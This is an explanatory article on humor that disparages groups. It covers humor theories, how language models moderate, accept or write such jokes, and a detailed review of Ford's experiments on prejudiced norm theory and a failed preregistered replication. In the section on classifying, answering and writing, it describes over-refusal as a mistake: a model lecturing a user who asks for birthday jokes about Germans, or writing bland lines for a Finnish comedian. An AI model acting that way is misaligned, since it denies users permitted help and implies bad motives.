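# How AI Systems Should Judge and Generate Humor That Disparages Groups

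## What disparagement humor is, and the three decisions it forces on an AI system

Disparagement humor amuses by belittling a person or a social group, such as a nationality, religion, sex or profession. Jokes about groups trouble moderators and software developers most. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly have to handle this humor because companies use them to moderate posts and users ask them to write jokes and the funny parts of speeches. Psychologists, philosophers and developers disagree about which of these jokes do harm and what a model should do with them.

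Later studies quote the definition of disparagement humor from *Disparagement humor* (2008), a review of the field by the psychologists Mark Ferguson and Thomas Ford. Pound's *Jokes are No Laughing Matter* cites it as covering remarks that amuse through "the denigration, derogation, or belittlement of a given target". Ford's article for general readers in The Conversation narrows the target to "a social group or its representatives". The word "representatives" matters because most such jokes feature one invented person who stands for the whole group.

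Disparagement humor involves a speaker who tells the joke, a target it is about, and a listener who hears it. Sigmund Freud had already noticed these three roles. According to Dallas Baptist University's summary of his book on jokes, a joke needs a teller, a second person who laughs along, and a third at whose expense they laugh. One person can fill two roles. A woman who hears a joke about women is both listener and target, and a Finn who jokes about Finns is both speaker and target.

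### Insults, passing mentions and satire

A disparaging joke, as Ford describes it in The Conversation, expresses hostility toward a group while implying that the hostility doesn't count because the speaker was only joking. If someone says outright that women are no good at science, a listener can dispute the claim. If they say it as a joke, a listener who objects must first argue that they meant anything by it. According to Ford's prejudiced norm theory, which builds on this double message, such jokes signal to prejudiced people that those around them tolerate discrimination. Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015), in *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, conclude that the jokes release prejudice people already hold rather than create it.

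A joke can also name a group without being about it. The philosopher Luvell Anderson discusses a test for jokes about race, in which the group doesn't matter if replacing it with another leaves effectively the same joke. According to Anderson's *Why so serious?* (2023), the group matters only if the joke expresses a stereotype of it or the listener needs the reference to get the point. An old joke of Arthur Schopenhauer's shows how much this depends on the listener. A man says that he likes walking alone, and an Austrian answers that he does too, "therefore we can go together." A reader today could replace the Austrian with a Belgian or a dentist without changing the joke. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* compares Austrian jokes of that period with the Polish jokes of 1960s America, whose audiences heard the nationality and expected a fool, so the nationality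 was part of the joke for listeners who knew the convention.

Satire of prejudice is harder to separate from disparagement because it often uses the same stereotypes. Anderson (2015), in *When Is Humour Racist Humour*, counts a joke that rests on a racial stereotype as merely racial if the speaker aims to subvert the stereotype and can reasonably expect the audience to see that aim. If the speaker has that aim but can't reasonably expect the audience to see it, the joke is "racially insensitive." A large part of an audience can miss the aim. In the 1970s, researchers studied viewers of *All in the Family*, an American sitcom about a bigot named Archie Bunker. Less prejudiced viewers thought the show was mocking Archie, while more prejudiced viewers enjoyed it for mocking the people he disliked. Ford, who recounts the study in The Conversation, writes that the satire backfired with the more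 prejudiced viewers, though a difference in how people interpreted the show does not establish that watching it changed anyone.

### Why people laugh

Superiority theory traces laughter to a feeling of being better than someone else, which Thomas Hobbes called "sudden glory" in 1651. The theory fails as an account of all humor. Francis Hutcheson pointed out a century later that people laugh at odd figures of speech, which give them nobody to look down on, and that a gentleman who passes beggars in his coach feels better off without finding them funny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* therefore separates the strong claim that all humor involves superiority from the weak claim that a good deal of it does. The weak claim holds up well for jokes about groups. Woodzicka and Ford (2010), in *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor*, review studies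 in which both men and women enjoyed sexist jokes more if they scored high on hostile sexism, meaning antagonism toward women as measured by a standard questionnaire. Most of this work is weakened by its reliance on self-reported amusement. Brodzinsky and colleagues also scored facial expressions in a 1981 study, and found that women who had rated absurd cartoons above disparaging ones smiled about equally at both.

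According to incongruity theory, now the leading account, humor comes from a mismatch between what the listener expects and what arrives. Kant's example was an Indian guest in Surat who sees beer foam out of a bottle and wonders how anyone got the foam in. Kant denied that we laugh because we feel cleverer than the guest, though a modern reader may doubt this, since he calls the guest ignorant in the same sentence. Some psychologists add that the pleasure comes from resolving the mismatch by finding an idea that makes the punchline fit. In jokes about groups, that idea is often a stereotype. To follow a joke about a Scot's wallet, a listener has to know that Scots have a reputation for thrift. Whether the listener also has to believe the stereotype is disputed. The philosopher Merrie Bergmann held that someone who knows of a sexist belief but doesn't hold it can see why others laugh at a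 joke that depends on it, but won't find the joke funny. Anderson is unconvinced, since a listener may be laughing at the delivery.

Benign violation theory is the most recent of the three. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, propose that people laugh when something seems both wrong and all right at the same time. It can seem all right because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote. In one of their experiments, students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to recruit members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers reported disgust at similar rates (65% and 69%), but 92% of non-churchgoers reported amusement, compared with 62% of churchgoers. Only 39 students read the church version, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the theory extends to jokes about groups, a belittling joke should seem more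 harmless, and so funnier, to listeners outside the group, but McGraw and Warren's experiments did not test that. Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, add that the theory does not account for disagreement between the teller and the listener, which is most likely when one has power over the other.

These accounts can all be partly right because they cover different aspects of humor, but they differ on how much a laugh reveals about the person laughing. If superiority theory correctly explains why someone laughs at a joke about Finns, that person looks down on Finns a little, whereas if incongruity theory does, the person may only know the stereotypes about them. A model often receives only the text of the joke, which is the same in both cases.

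### Classifying, answering and writing

When a social network uses a model as a moderator, the model judges jokes that people have already written. Its label determines whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer. If the model is too strict, it removes a Finn's joke about Finns, or Chris Rock's joke at the 2016 Academy Awards, which he opened by calling them the "White People's Choice Awards" to make a point about racism in the film industry. A model that is too lenient leaves up twenty jokes about women drivers under one woman's post about her new car, because each one looks like a joke on its own.

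When a user asks for a joke, the model has to decide whether to help before there is a joke to judge, based on the sentence or two the user has written. If a user asks for jokes about Germans for a German friend's fortieth birthday and the model responds with a paragraph on the dangers of stereotypes, that is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. It also slightly insults the user by implying a bad motive. The opposite mistake is to supply the same jokes to a user who has just said that a new German coworker needs humbling.

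After a model agrees to write humor, it must separately decide what to write. A user might ask for a comic sketch set in an office without mentioning any group, and the model might write a stingy accountant from one country and a lazy receptionist from another. No refusal rule would have caught this, because nothing in the request called for refusal. At this stage, an overly cautious model writes bland material instead of refusing. A Finnish comedian who wants help with a routine about Finnish silence might get accurate but unfunny lines about how every culture communicates in its own way.

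When the model writes a joke, it also comes closest to being the speaker. Anderson argues that anyone who thinks it matters who tells a joke should judge particular tellings rather than the joke in the abstract. But unlike with a human comedian, it is unclear who is telling a joke that a model wrote. The model composed the line, the user asked for it and may read it aloud as his own, and a company's name may appear at the top of the screen. The popular distinction between punching up (joking about people with more power than the speaker) and punching down (joking about people with less) depends on knowing who the speaker is.

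### Where a model's behavior comes from

A model's taste in jokes comes from its training. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including joke collections, scripts and forum threads, so it learns both the forms of jokes and the stereotypes they rely on. People, or another model in their place, then compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. If the raters tend to mark down jokes about religion but not jokes about lawyers, the model will learn the same preference, even though no one decided that it should.

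People did decide some of it. Large developers publish written rules for their models and use them in training. The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, adds its own instructions, which users normally don't see. A comedy app and a bank can therefore run the same model and get quite different answers to the same request. There may also be a separate filter, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message and the model's answer and can block either.

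These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. A user who asks for a joke about Germans and is refused can't tell whether the refusal came from the raters' taste, a developer's rule, the bank's caution, or a filter that reacted to one word. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the behavior, because an operator can quickly rewrite its own instructions but can't retrain the model.

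### One joke in three places

Finns have a joke about their own reserve: a shy Finn looks at his own shoes while he talks to you, and "an extroverted Finn looks at your shoes." Visit Finland's *Finnish people are warm, open and sincere* presents it as an example of self-deprecating national humor and adds that Finns secretly enjoy giving foreigners this picture of themselves. A tourism site has reason to find the joke charming, but it is mild on any reading. Dartmouth's *The Extroverted Engineer Joke* records the same line about engineers, from an informant who had heard it in a computer science course. The punchline works for any group with a reputation for shyness, but only for such a group. Because the joke depends on that stereotype, it is still disparagement humor.

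At a wedding, the best man tells the joke about the groom, who is Finnish. The guests know that the two have been friends since school. They hear it as a remark about one man they are fond of, with his nationality as the pretext, and the groom can tease the best man back in his own speech. In Kant and Norman's scheme, the social distances between speaker, target and listener are all short, and nobody has to guess at the intention. The distances are shorter still if the best man is also Finnish. Freud emphasized this kind of closeness in his book on wit. In the Project Gutenberg translation, he contrasts the jokes Jews tell about themselves, which draw on knowledge of their real faults and merits, with the jokes outsiders tell about them, nearly all of which he thought brutal.

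Now an editor prints the line in a company newsletter, under a photograph of two engineers who have just transferred from Helsinki. The speaker is, in effect, their employer. The two Finns are both the target and part of the audience, they did not choose the joke, and several hundred colleagues who have never met them learn from it what to expect of them. The line about shoes starts to sound like a comment on who speaks up in meetings. In a 1994 survey by Hemmasi and colleagues, reviewed by Woodzicka and Ford, people were more likely to regard a sexist joke as harassment when it came from a male supervisor than from a male coworker. A joke about shyness is much less serious than harassment, but a new employee who dislikes it faces some of the same awkwardness about complaining.

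Then a stranger asks an airline's public chatbot for a joke about Finns, and it replies with the same words. The stranger may be a homesick Finn, or someone who wants a line to use on the Finnish family next door, and the chatbot gives both the same answer. Kant and Norman suggest that when a sighted person jokes about blindness, listeners may take it differently if they believe the speaker has been close to someone blind. The chatbot has no Finnish friends and did not grow up in Finland, so a reader who wonders whether the joke is affectionate knows only that it came from the airline.

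## Experiments on whether jokes make discrimination more acceptable

A model has little reason to withhold a joke about Finns that only amuses people, but it has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's taste if the joke also makes some of them more willing to tolerate unfair treatment of a Finnish colleague. Thomas Ford and his collaborators have run experiments on whether jokes have this kind of effect since about 2000, mostly with jokes about women.

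There is little evidence for the assumption, made by many writers on humor, that disparaging jokes do their damage by teaching or strengthening stereotypes. *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) reviews three experiments in which Olson, Maio and Hobden gave people jokes about men or lawyers, serious insults to the same groups, or neutral jokes, and then measured their stereotypes and attitudes. Only one of 83 statistical analyses showed an effect of the jokes, when about four would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But men and lawyers are not weak groups, and the experimenters didn't check beforehand who disliked them, so an effect on prejudiced listeners remained possible. *Effects of exposure to sexist humor on perceptions of normative tolerance of sexism* (Ford, Wentzel and Lorion, 2001) tested for such an effect and found that sexist jokes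 did not make men's stereotypes of women more negative, even among men high in hostile sexism.

Telling jokes may affect people differently from hearing them. In other experiments that Ford and Ferguson review, people who recited jokes about lawyers later reported a worse opinion of lawyers, and Canadians who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders described Newfoundlanders using more negative stereotypes. Humor may not have caused these effects, since people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they say, even when they aren't joking.

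### Prejudiced norm theory

Ford and Ferguson proposed that disparaging jokes do harm by changing what listeners believe the people around them will accept. Many people who dislike a group see nothing wrong with the dislike but hide it because they expect disapproval. Ford and Lorion had found this pattern in a questionnaire about motives, where people high in hostile sexism had stronger external reasons for avoiding sexist behavior, such as what others would think, and weaker reasons of their own. Such a person needs to know what the people around him will tolerate, and may take a joke as a sign of it. Ford and Ferguson's theory has four propositions.

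1. A joke comes with cues that it is a joke. They prompt the listener to drop the usual serious way of taking a message and adopt a humor mindset, which is playful and uncritical.
2. A listener who takes a disparaging joke in this way tacitly agrees to a local rule that nobody here needs to be critical of discrimination against the group. A listener who objects to the joke does not agree to the rule.
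3. The listener then applies the rule to his own reactions, and tolerates discrimination that he would otherwise have criticized or felt ashamed of.
4. All of this depends on how prejudiced the listener already is. Prejudiced people are more likely to take the joke playfully, to infer the rule from it, and to follow the rule.

Suppose two men in an office hear the same joke about women drivers. One has nothing against women, and the theory predicts that the joke won't change how he judges the next unfair remark about a female colleague. The other is prejudiced against women but has kept quiet about it. When his colleagues laugh, he concludes that they wouldn't mind much if he spoke up. His opinion of women hasn't changed, but he now thinks he can get away with more in that office. In Ford's terms, the joke has released his existing prejudice. The theory doesn't predict how long this effect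 lasts or whether it carries over to other settings.

Ford and Ferguson also suggest that mild jokes may release more prejudice than vicious ones. In earlier experiments, people found it less funny when someone they disliked suffered badly than when that person suffered a little. A very cruel joke might therefore make even a prejudiced listener take it seriously. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a moderator who removes only the cruelest jokes leaves up the ones that release more prejudice.

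### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same design as *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues, 2013). The researchers recruited 80 men in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 20 cents each. Each man first answered eleven questions that measure hostile sexism, such as whether women "seek to gain power by getting control over men." Then, in a task the researchers presented as unrelated, he imagined himself among the staff of a local newspaper as they chatted. Each man read one of three randomly assigned conversations, which contained four sexist jokes and a neutral one, five neutral jokes, or four serious sexist remarks and a neutral one. Still imagining himself at the newspaper, he then rated five statements such as "In general, relations between men and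 women are fair." His average rating measured how far he accepted current relations between the sexes.

The group that read serious remarks matters most for the theory because it lets researchers separate the effect of joking from the effect of hearing women belittled. Any reminder of a stereotype can affect the next judgment, which psychologists call priming. In 1997 Ford had found that White participants judged a Black person more stereotypically after comedy sketches that disparaged Black people. With no serious version to compare, he attributed the result to priming. If a joke and a serious remark carry the same insult and only the joke has an effect, priming can't explain the difference.

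The comparison depends on how closely the jokes match the serious remarks. One pair matches closely. In the joke, a man answers a woman's romantic request by handing her his clothes to fold, and in the serious version a speaker says that laundry is a woman's job. Another pair matches less well, because the joke is about a woman who has left the kitchen and the remark is that wives become less attractive and nag more. Raters in a pilot study found the two sets equally sexist overall, which makes such mismatches less of a concern. But the men who read the remarks also read a note that these were the speakers' real beliefs, so the two groups differed in how sincere the speakers seemed as well as in whether they were joking. Doubt about sincerity may be part of what joking is, but the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

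### What counts as a result

Since the theory applies only to prejudiced listeners, comparing the average person who read sexist jokes with the average person who didn't is not a proper test of it. The prediction is that the effect of the jokes depends on the reader's prejudice. Statisticians call this an interaction. With jokes and a single comparison group, the researchers would fit an equation of this form:

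tolerance = a + b × joke + c × prejudice + d × (joke × prejudice)

Here "joke" is 1 for people who read disparaging jokes and 0 for everyone else. Tolerance rises with prejudice at a rate of c in the comparison group and c + d among people who read the jokes. The interaction, d, is the difference between the two slopes, and the theory predicts that it is positive. Ford's articles report slopes in standardized units, so a slope of .5 means that a person one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more prejudiced than another is on average half a standard deviation more tolerant of discrimination.

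In the 2013 experiment, as the theory predicts, men's hostility toward women was closely related to how fair they thought relations between the sexes were, but only after sexist jokes. The slope relating the two was .66 after sexist jokes, −.01 after serious sexist remarks and .08 after neutral jokes.

Two details complicate this result. First, average acceptance was almost the same after sexist jokes (4.05 on a seven-point scale) as after neutral ones (4.08), so if the sexist jokes made the more hostile men more accepting, they also made the less hostile men less accepting, perhaps by annoying them. The theory predicts only the first change. Second, hostile sexism happened to vary almost twice as much among the men who read sexist jokes as among those who read neutral ones, and a standardized slope tends to be steeper where people differ more. In the questionnaires' own units, the slopes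 are about .52 for sexist jokes and .10 for neutral ones. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that difference at one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The evidence for a difference between sexist jokes and serious remarks is stronger, at a little over two standard errors.

### Supervisors, donations and budget cuts

The 2013 research measured opinions about society at large, while earlier experiments measured reactions to the treatment of a particular woman or women's organization. In Ford's *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (2000), participants read about a male supervisor who addressed a new female employee by a pet name and made clear that he didn't expect much of her. Men and women high in hostile sexism judged him more leniently after sexist jokes than after neutral jokes or serious sexist remarks, but those low in hostile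 sexism did not.

A follow-up experiment in the same article is the best evidence for the humor mindset. Ford asked some participants to pay attention to the underlying message of the jokes. They read the same jokes as everyone else, but the jokes no longer made people high in hostile sexism more lenient. If the stereotypes in the jokes had caused the leniency on their own, changing how people read them shouldn't have removed it.

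Ford then varied who told the jokes. Sexist jokes made people high in hostile sexism more lenient when the tellers were women or their sex was unknown, but not when the tellers were men. Ford and Ferguson explain that these listeners probably saw men's jokes about women as real hostility and so took them seriously. This is the opposite of what most people would expect, though a joke about women may well offend fewer listeners when a woman tells it.

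Ford, Wentzel and Lorion asked men to imagine that they were the patronizing supervisor. Those high in hostile sexism expected to feel less guilt and shame after sexist jokes than after serious remarks or neutral jokes. They also thought the other participants would be more tolerant of the supervisor's behavior, and this belief is the perceived rule the theory describes. Ford and Ferguson later combined these data with a pilot study to test the whole chain, from joke to playful mindset to perceived rule to reduced guilt. All the links were in the predicted direction, but the test for the more hostile men included about two dozen people, and the link from mindset to perceived rule fell just short of statistical significance. Ford and Ferguson call the analysis preliminary.

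None of this showed that anyone would act differently. Ford and three graduate students tested this in two experiments in *More Than "Just a Joke"* (2008), described in a university press release on Newswise. In one, men imagined belonging to a work group and reported how much they would give to a women's organization. The more sexist men were willing to give less after sexist jokes, but not after serious sexist remarks or neutral jokes. In the other, men watched five comedy clips and then helped decide how a university should divide funding cuts among student organizations. After clips that demeaned women, men higher in hostile sexism cut the women's organization's funding more than other organizations' funding. Triplett (2011), in *Not All Groups Are Equal*, a master's thesis from Ford's department, adds that the men's belief that others would approve of the cuts accounted statistically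 for the link between their sexism and the size of the cuts.

Cutting a budget is much closer to real discrimination than rating imagined guilt. But the men in the budget experiment saw either sexist or neutral comedy, and none saw the same sexist material presented seriously. The sexist content could have primed them to make the cuts even without the humor, so this experiment is a weaker test of whether humor itself was responsible.

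### Why the target should matter

In the experiments so far, the jokes targeted women. Ford and his colleagues used the normative window model, which Ferguson developed with Chris Crandall, to predict what would happen with other groups. As Triplett explains it, the model sorts groups by whether society considers prejudice against them justified and by how much people agree about that. Nearly everyone thinks it is right to dislike terrorists and racists, and wrong to be prejudiced against firefighters or doctors. The model places women and racial, religious and sexual minorities between these extremes, in a region of normative ambiguity, where prejudice is officially wrong but people don't firmly agree that it is.

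A joke can release only prejudice that people are holding back. People who loathe terrorists already say so, and a joke gives them no new permission. Disapproval of prejudice against firefighters is so widespread that one joke is unlikely to shift it. When a group is in the ambiguous region, some people dislike it and feel pressure to hide that, but they are not sure the people around them would object if they showed it. The model therefore predicts that jokes will release prejudice against these groups but not against terrorists.

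A group's position in the model can also differ between countries or change within one country over twenty years. Gallup found that 40% of Americans considered homosexuality morally acceptable in 2001 and 56% in 2011, and in the model, gay people moved from the region of justified prejudice into the ambiguous one. In most places there is little hidden hostility toward Finns for a joke about shoes to release, but there would be more in a town where people resent Finnish immigrants.

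### Muslims, terrorists, gay people and racists

Ford, Triplett and colleagues (2014), in *Not all groups are equal*, tested these predictions in three experiments. They began with Muslims, whom they placed in the ambiguous region because American polls showed mixed attitudes. In 2002, 80% of respondents thought people unfairly singled out Muslims for discrimination. But the share who thought Islam encourages violence against non-Muslims rose from 14% in 2002 to 33% in 2006.

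The first experiment closely copied the 2001 one. The 101 participants, none of them Muslim, imagined working at an upscale clothing store where coworkers told two jokes about Muslims, made similar but serious remarks, or told only neutral jokes. They then read about a manager who kept a new employee in the stockroom because she wore a burqa, and told her to dress more like an American. They rated how ashamed, disappointed and critical of themselves they would feel if they had done the same. After the jokes about Muslims, more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad (a slope of −.63). After the serious remarks and the neutral jokes, the slopes were −.17 and −.07, neither reliably different from zero. On the seven-point scale, each additional standard deviation of prejudice went with about 1.4 points less shame after the jokes about Muslims and 0.3 points less after the serious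 remarks.

Few of these participants were highly prejudiced. Average prejudice was about 3 on a nine-point scale, so someone a standard deviation above average was only around the midpoint. If the result is right, the jokes affected moderately prejudiced people, who are much more common than committed bigots.

The evidence for the perceived rule was weaker here than the evidence for reduced shame. After the jokes, the more prejudiced participants were, the more tolerant they expected others to be of the manager (a slope of .49, against .18 and .12 in the other groups), but the differences between those slopes were not significant. Among people who had read the jokes, perceived tolerance statistically accounted for part of the link between prejudice and shame. An analysis within one group can't show that the jokes caused the perception, though, because prejudiced people may assume that others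 agree with them.

In the second experiment, 205 people read jokes about Muslims, jokes about terrorists, or neutral jokes. They then played a prison warden deciding how much access prisoners had to things such as showers, books and family visits. Half the participants were in charge of Muslim prisoners and half of members of a local terrorist organization. Both groups of prisoners were there mostly for theft and vandalism. More prejudiced participants gave Muslim prisoners less access in every condition, but the link between prejudice and access was stronger after jokes about Muslims (−.68) than after neutral jokes (−.36). For terrorist prisoners, the jokes made no detectable difference. That fits the model, but participants disliked terrorists so uniformly (7.9 out of 9 on average) that their attitudes varied too little to predict much.

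Jokes about terrorists also strengthened the link between prejudice and harsh treatment of Muslim prisoners (−.62). Many Americans associate Muslims with terrorists, and the effect of the jokes seems to have carried over from the acceptable target to the other group. A moderator who approves a joke because its stated target deserves it could miss this effect. But again, no group read serious remarks for comparison, so a reminder of terrorism might have had the same effect without humor.

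The third experiment used the budget task with 162 White heterosexual students, who believed that their university would consider their recommendations. They read jokes about gay men, jokes about racists, or neutral jokes. The organizations facing cuts included a gay and lesbian association for half the students and a "Southern Heritage" association, devoted to the advancement of White people, for the other half. Prejudice against gay people predicted larger cuts to the gay and lesbian association after the antigay jokes (.61) but not after the antiracist jokes (.13) or neutral ones (.10). Dislike of racists did not significantly predict cuts to the Southern Heritage association in any condition. This time opinions of racists varied widely, so a lack of variation can't explain this result.

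The researchers conclude that jokes about racists are harmless in a way that jokes about gay people are not. The data support the claim about gay people better than the claim about racists. After antiracist jokes, the slope relating dislike of racists to cuts in the Southern Heritage association's budget was .30. With about 27 people in the group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about .6, which would equal the slope for the gay association. Also, if people already feel free to act on their dislike of racists, as the model assumes, that dislike should predict the cuts whatever they have just read, but after neutral jokes the slope was only .12. Perhaps some students didn't think of the Southern Heritage association as racist. They cut its budget about as much as the gay association's (28% and 30% of the total), which is surprising if everyone feels free to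 punish it.

### Gay men and politicians in Santiago

In the 2014 experiments, the researchers used polls and general argument to decide which region each group belonged to. With this method, a group can be moved to another region afterward if the results don't match the prediction. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019), in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, avoided this problem by first asking residents of Santiago, Chile, how acceptable prejudice against different groups was. The residents placed gay men in the ambiguous region and regarded prejudice against politicians as completely acceptable.

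In a second study, participants read jokes about one of these groups, serious disparaging comments, or nothing disparaging. Jokes about gay men made prejudice against gay men seem more acceptable than the serious comments did, but jokes about politicians had no such effect on prejudice against politicians. Because it included serious comments, this study is a better test of humor than the prison and budget experiments. It was also done outside the United States, though still within Ford's circle of collaborators.

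The jokes about gay men also made prejudice against other groups in the ambiguous region seem more acceptable, even though the jokes didn't mention those groups. This spillover is broader than the one in the prison experiment, which was between groups that people associate with each other. Perhaps listeners took the jokes as a sign that the people around them don't care much about prejudice in general. However, the study measured how acceptable prejudice seemed, and people can notice that others tolerate prejudice without discriminating themselves.

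### How far small samples can be trusted

Apart from Santiago, the case for the theory depends on differences between slopes in the 2013 and 2014 experiments. A positive slope means that prejudice went with worse treatment, except for shame and prisoners' access, where a negative slope means this.

| Target and outcome | People per group (approx.) | After jokes about the target | After serious remarks | After neutral jokes |
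|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: acceptance of gender relations | 27 | .66 | −.01 | .08 |
| Muslim employee: expected shame | 34 | −.63 | −.17 | −.07 |
| Muslim prisoners: access granted | 34 | −.68 | not tested | −.36 |
| Terrorist prisoners: access granted | 34 | .12 | not tested | −.13 |
| Gay student association: budget cut | 27 | .61 | not tested | .10 |
| Southern Heritage association: budget cut | 27 | .30 | not tested | .12 |

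A slope from 27 people is a rough estimate. The .66 in the top row is compatible with a true value between about .4 and .8, and the .08 with one between −.3 and .45. An interaction is the difference between two such estimates, so errors in either one affect it. Each slope also depends heavily on the people at the ends of the prejudice scale. If prejudice follows a bell curve, about one person in six is more than a standard deviation above the average, or four or five people in a group of 27. Two unusual answers among them can noticeably change the slope.

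Small samples also exaggerate the effects they do find. If prejudice has no influence in the comparison group and each group has 27 people, the slope after jokes must be above about .5 for the difference to be significant. If the true slope is .3, most experiments of this size will miss the difference, and the few significant results will greatly overstate the slope. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published slopes will therefore be too large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between .3 and zero, researchers would need around 170 people in each group. Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, calculated in advance that they needed 344 people for the same chance of detecting a small effect of sexist comedy.

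The main interaction tests in the 2013 and 2014 articles all produced p-values between about .01 and .05, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. Large experiments on a real effect should usually produce much smaller values. We would expect a run of results that barely pass the .05 threshold if some failed experiments went unpublished, or if researchers had some freedom in choosing how to analyze the data. A real but modest effect can also produce such a run by chance.

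The results support the theory across several targets and different kinds of tasks, and without the theory it is hard to explain why the effect disappears when people read the jokes seriously. But Ford took part in nearly all of this work, and when other researchers repeated a related experiment by Thomae and Viki (2013) with their analyses fixed in advance, they did not find its effect.

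## Preregistered tests, and how far the findings reach a chatbot

The failed replication concerned a more alarming claim than any of Ford's. In *Why did the woman cross the road?*, Thomae and Viki (2013) reported that after sexist jokes, men high in hostile sexism rated themselves more likely to commit rape in imagined situations. Thomae later retested her own result. In *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023) repeated one of the experiments twice with larger samples and did not reproduce the effect.

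### Preregistration and Bayes factors

To preregister an experiment, researchers file a dated plan before they recruit anyone. It sets out the hypothesis, materials, number of participants and analysis. Without a plan, a researcher who has measured two kinds of sexism and several outcomes can analyze the data in many reasonable ways, and may in good faith choose one that gives a significant result. Researchers can still depart from a plan, but readers can see when they do. McLatchie and Thomae planned to recruit 220 men and, if the results were still unclear, to add more in batches of ten, up to 270. The results were unclear, but they recruited the last 50 all at once. They report this change, and say that checking after each batch would still have led them to recruit all 270.

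An ordinary significance test can't show that jokes have no effect. A p-value of .40 may mean that there is nothing to find, or that the sample was too small to find it. A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart by comparing two hypotheses directly:

B = (probability of the data if the jokes have the predicted effect) / (probability of the data if they have no effect)

If the Bayes factor (B) is 10, the data are ten times as probable under the prediction as under no effect, and if it is 0.1, they are ten times as probable under no effect. McLatchie and Thomae treat values above 3 or below 0.33 as moderate evidence, values above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence, and anything between 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. Someone who gave the effect a 50% chance before seeing a Bayes factor of 0.1 should lower that to about 9%.

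To calculate B, researchers have to say how large an effect they predict. If they predict a large effect, a small observed effect counts against that prediction, even if the small effect is real.

### The original experiment and its replications

In the original experiment, 107 men, just over half of them from Britain, filled in questionnaires on their attitudes to women and then rated five jokes. For one group, four of the five jokes were sexist, and for the other group only one was. The men then imagined themselves as the man in each of five date rape scenarios and reported whether they would have behaved as he did.

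McLatchie and Thomae recruited their participants, mostly Americans, through Mechanical Turk. One replication, with 268 men, used the original jokes, which came from Ford's experiments of 2000 and 2001. The other, with 262 men, used newer jokes because researchers had pilot-tested the old ones about 15 years earlier. Each replication had an 88% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the original one.

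As in Ford's work, the prediction is a positive interaction between hostile sexism and the jokes. The interaction was 0.09 in the original experiment, −0.12 in the replication with the old jokes and −0.04 in the replication with the new ones. The researchers coded sexist jokes as 1 and control jokes as −1, so adding the interaction to the average slope gives the slope after sexist jokes, and subtracting it gives the slope after control jokes. The table gives both slopes for a man of average benevolent sexism, in the questionnaires' own units.

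| Experiment | Men | Interaction | Slope after sexist jokes | Slope after control jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomae and Viki | 107 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Replication, old jokes | 268 | −0.12 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Replication, new jokes | 262 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In all three experiments, the more hostile a man was, the more likely he rated himself to behave like the man in the scenario, whichever jokes he had read. In the original, this link was about three times as strong after sexist jokes as after the other jokes. In the replications it was weaker after sexist jokes, and the difference was statistically significant with the old jokes. Nobody had predicted this reversal, and it may well be due to chance.

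The Bayes factor for the interaction was 0.17 with the old jokes and 0.31 with the new ones. Both are moderate evidence against the predicted effect, though only just with the new jokes. When McLatchie and Thomae pooled both replications with the original study, the Bayes factor was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times as probable if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed.

That figure makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers couldn't use the original result to set the prediction for pooled data that included it, so they used a rule of thumb that allowed for effects several times larger than the original. A rough calculation from the published figures, comparing the two replications alone with an effect of the original size, gives a Bayes factor of about 0.15, or odds of about seven to one against the effect. That is still a clear failure to replicate.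 The original evidence was also weak, with a p-value of .05 for the interaction and an inconclusive Bayes factor of 1.85.

There are some reasons to doubt the replications too. They had no attention checks, and when the men were free to add their own joke, some pasted in irrelevant text. Removing these men made little difference. A more serious problem is that participants rated the control jokes as fairly sexist, at 3.63 and 3.10 on a seven-point scale, whereas the original participants had seen almost no sexism in theirs. If both groups thought they were reading sexist humor, the two conditions differed less than intended. This explanation fits the replication with new jokes better, because participants rated its sexist set at only 3.83. In the replication with the old jokes, they rated the sexist set at 5.05, well above the control jokes, yet the result went further against the prediction.

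### What the failure means for Ford's experiments

The replications did not measure tolerance of discrimination, donations or budget cuts. Rape is also an odd outcome for testing a theory about unsettled norms, because five jokes might persuade a man that his colleagues wouldn't object to a patronizing supervisor, but are unlikely to persuade him that they wouldn't object to rape. McLatchie and Thomae did not measure what the men thought others would tolerate, so their data can't show which step of the theory failed. They say the theory may still hold for other expressions of sexism.

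But researchers had counted the original result as support for the theory, and that support is now gone. The original also resembled Ford's experiments in using some of the same jokes and the same measure of hostile sexism, and in having a small sample and an interaction that barely reached significance. Disparagement humor may affect tolerance even if it doesn't affect rape proclivity, but nobody seems to have published a preregistered replication of Ford's experiments, or a meta-analysis (a study that statistically pools all the results on a question) of the effects of disparagement humor.

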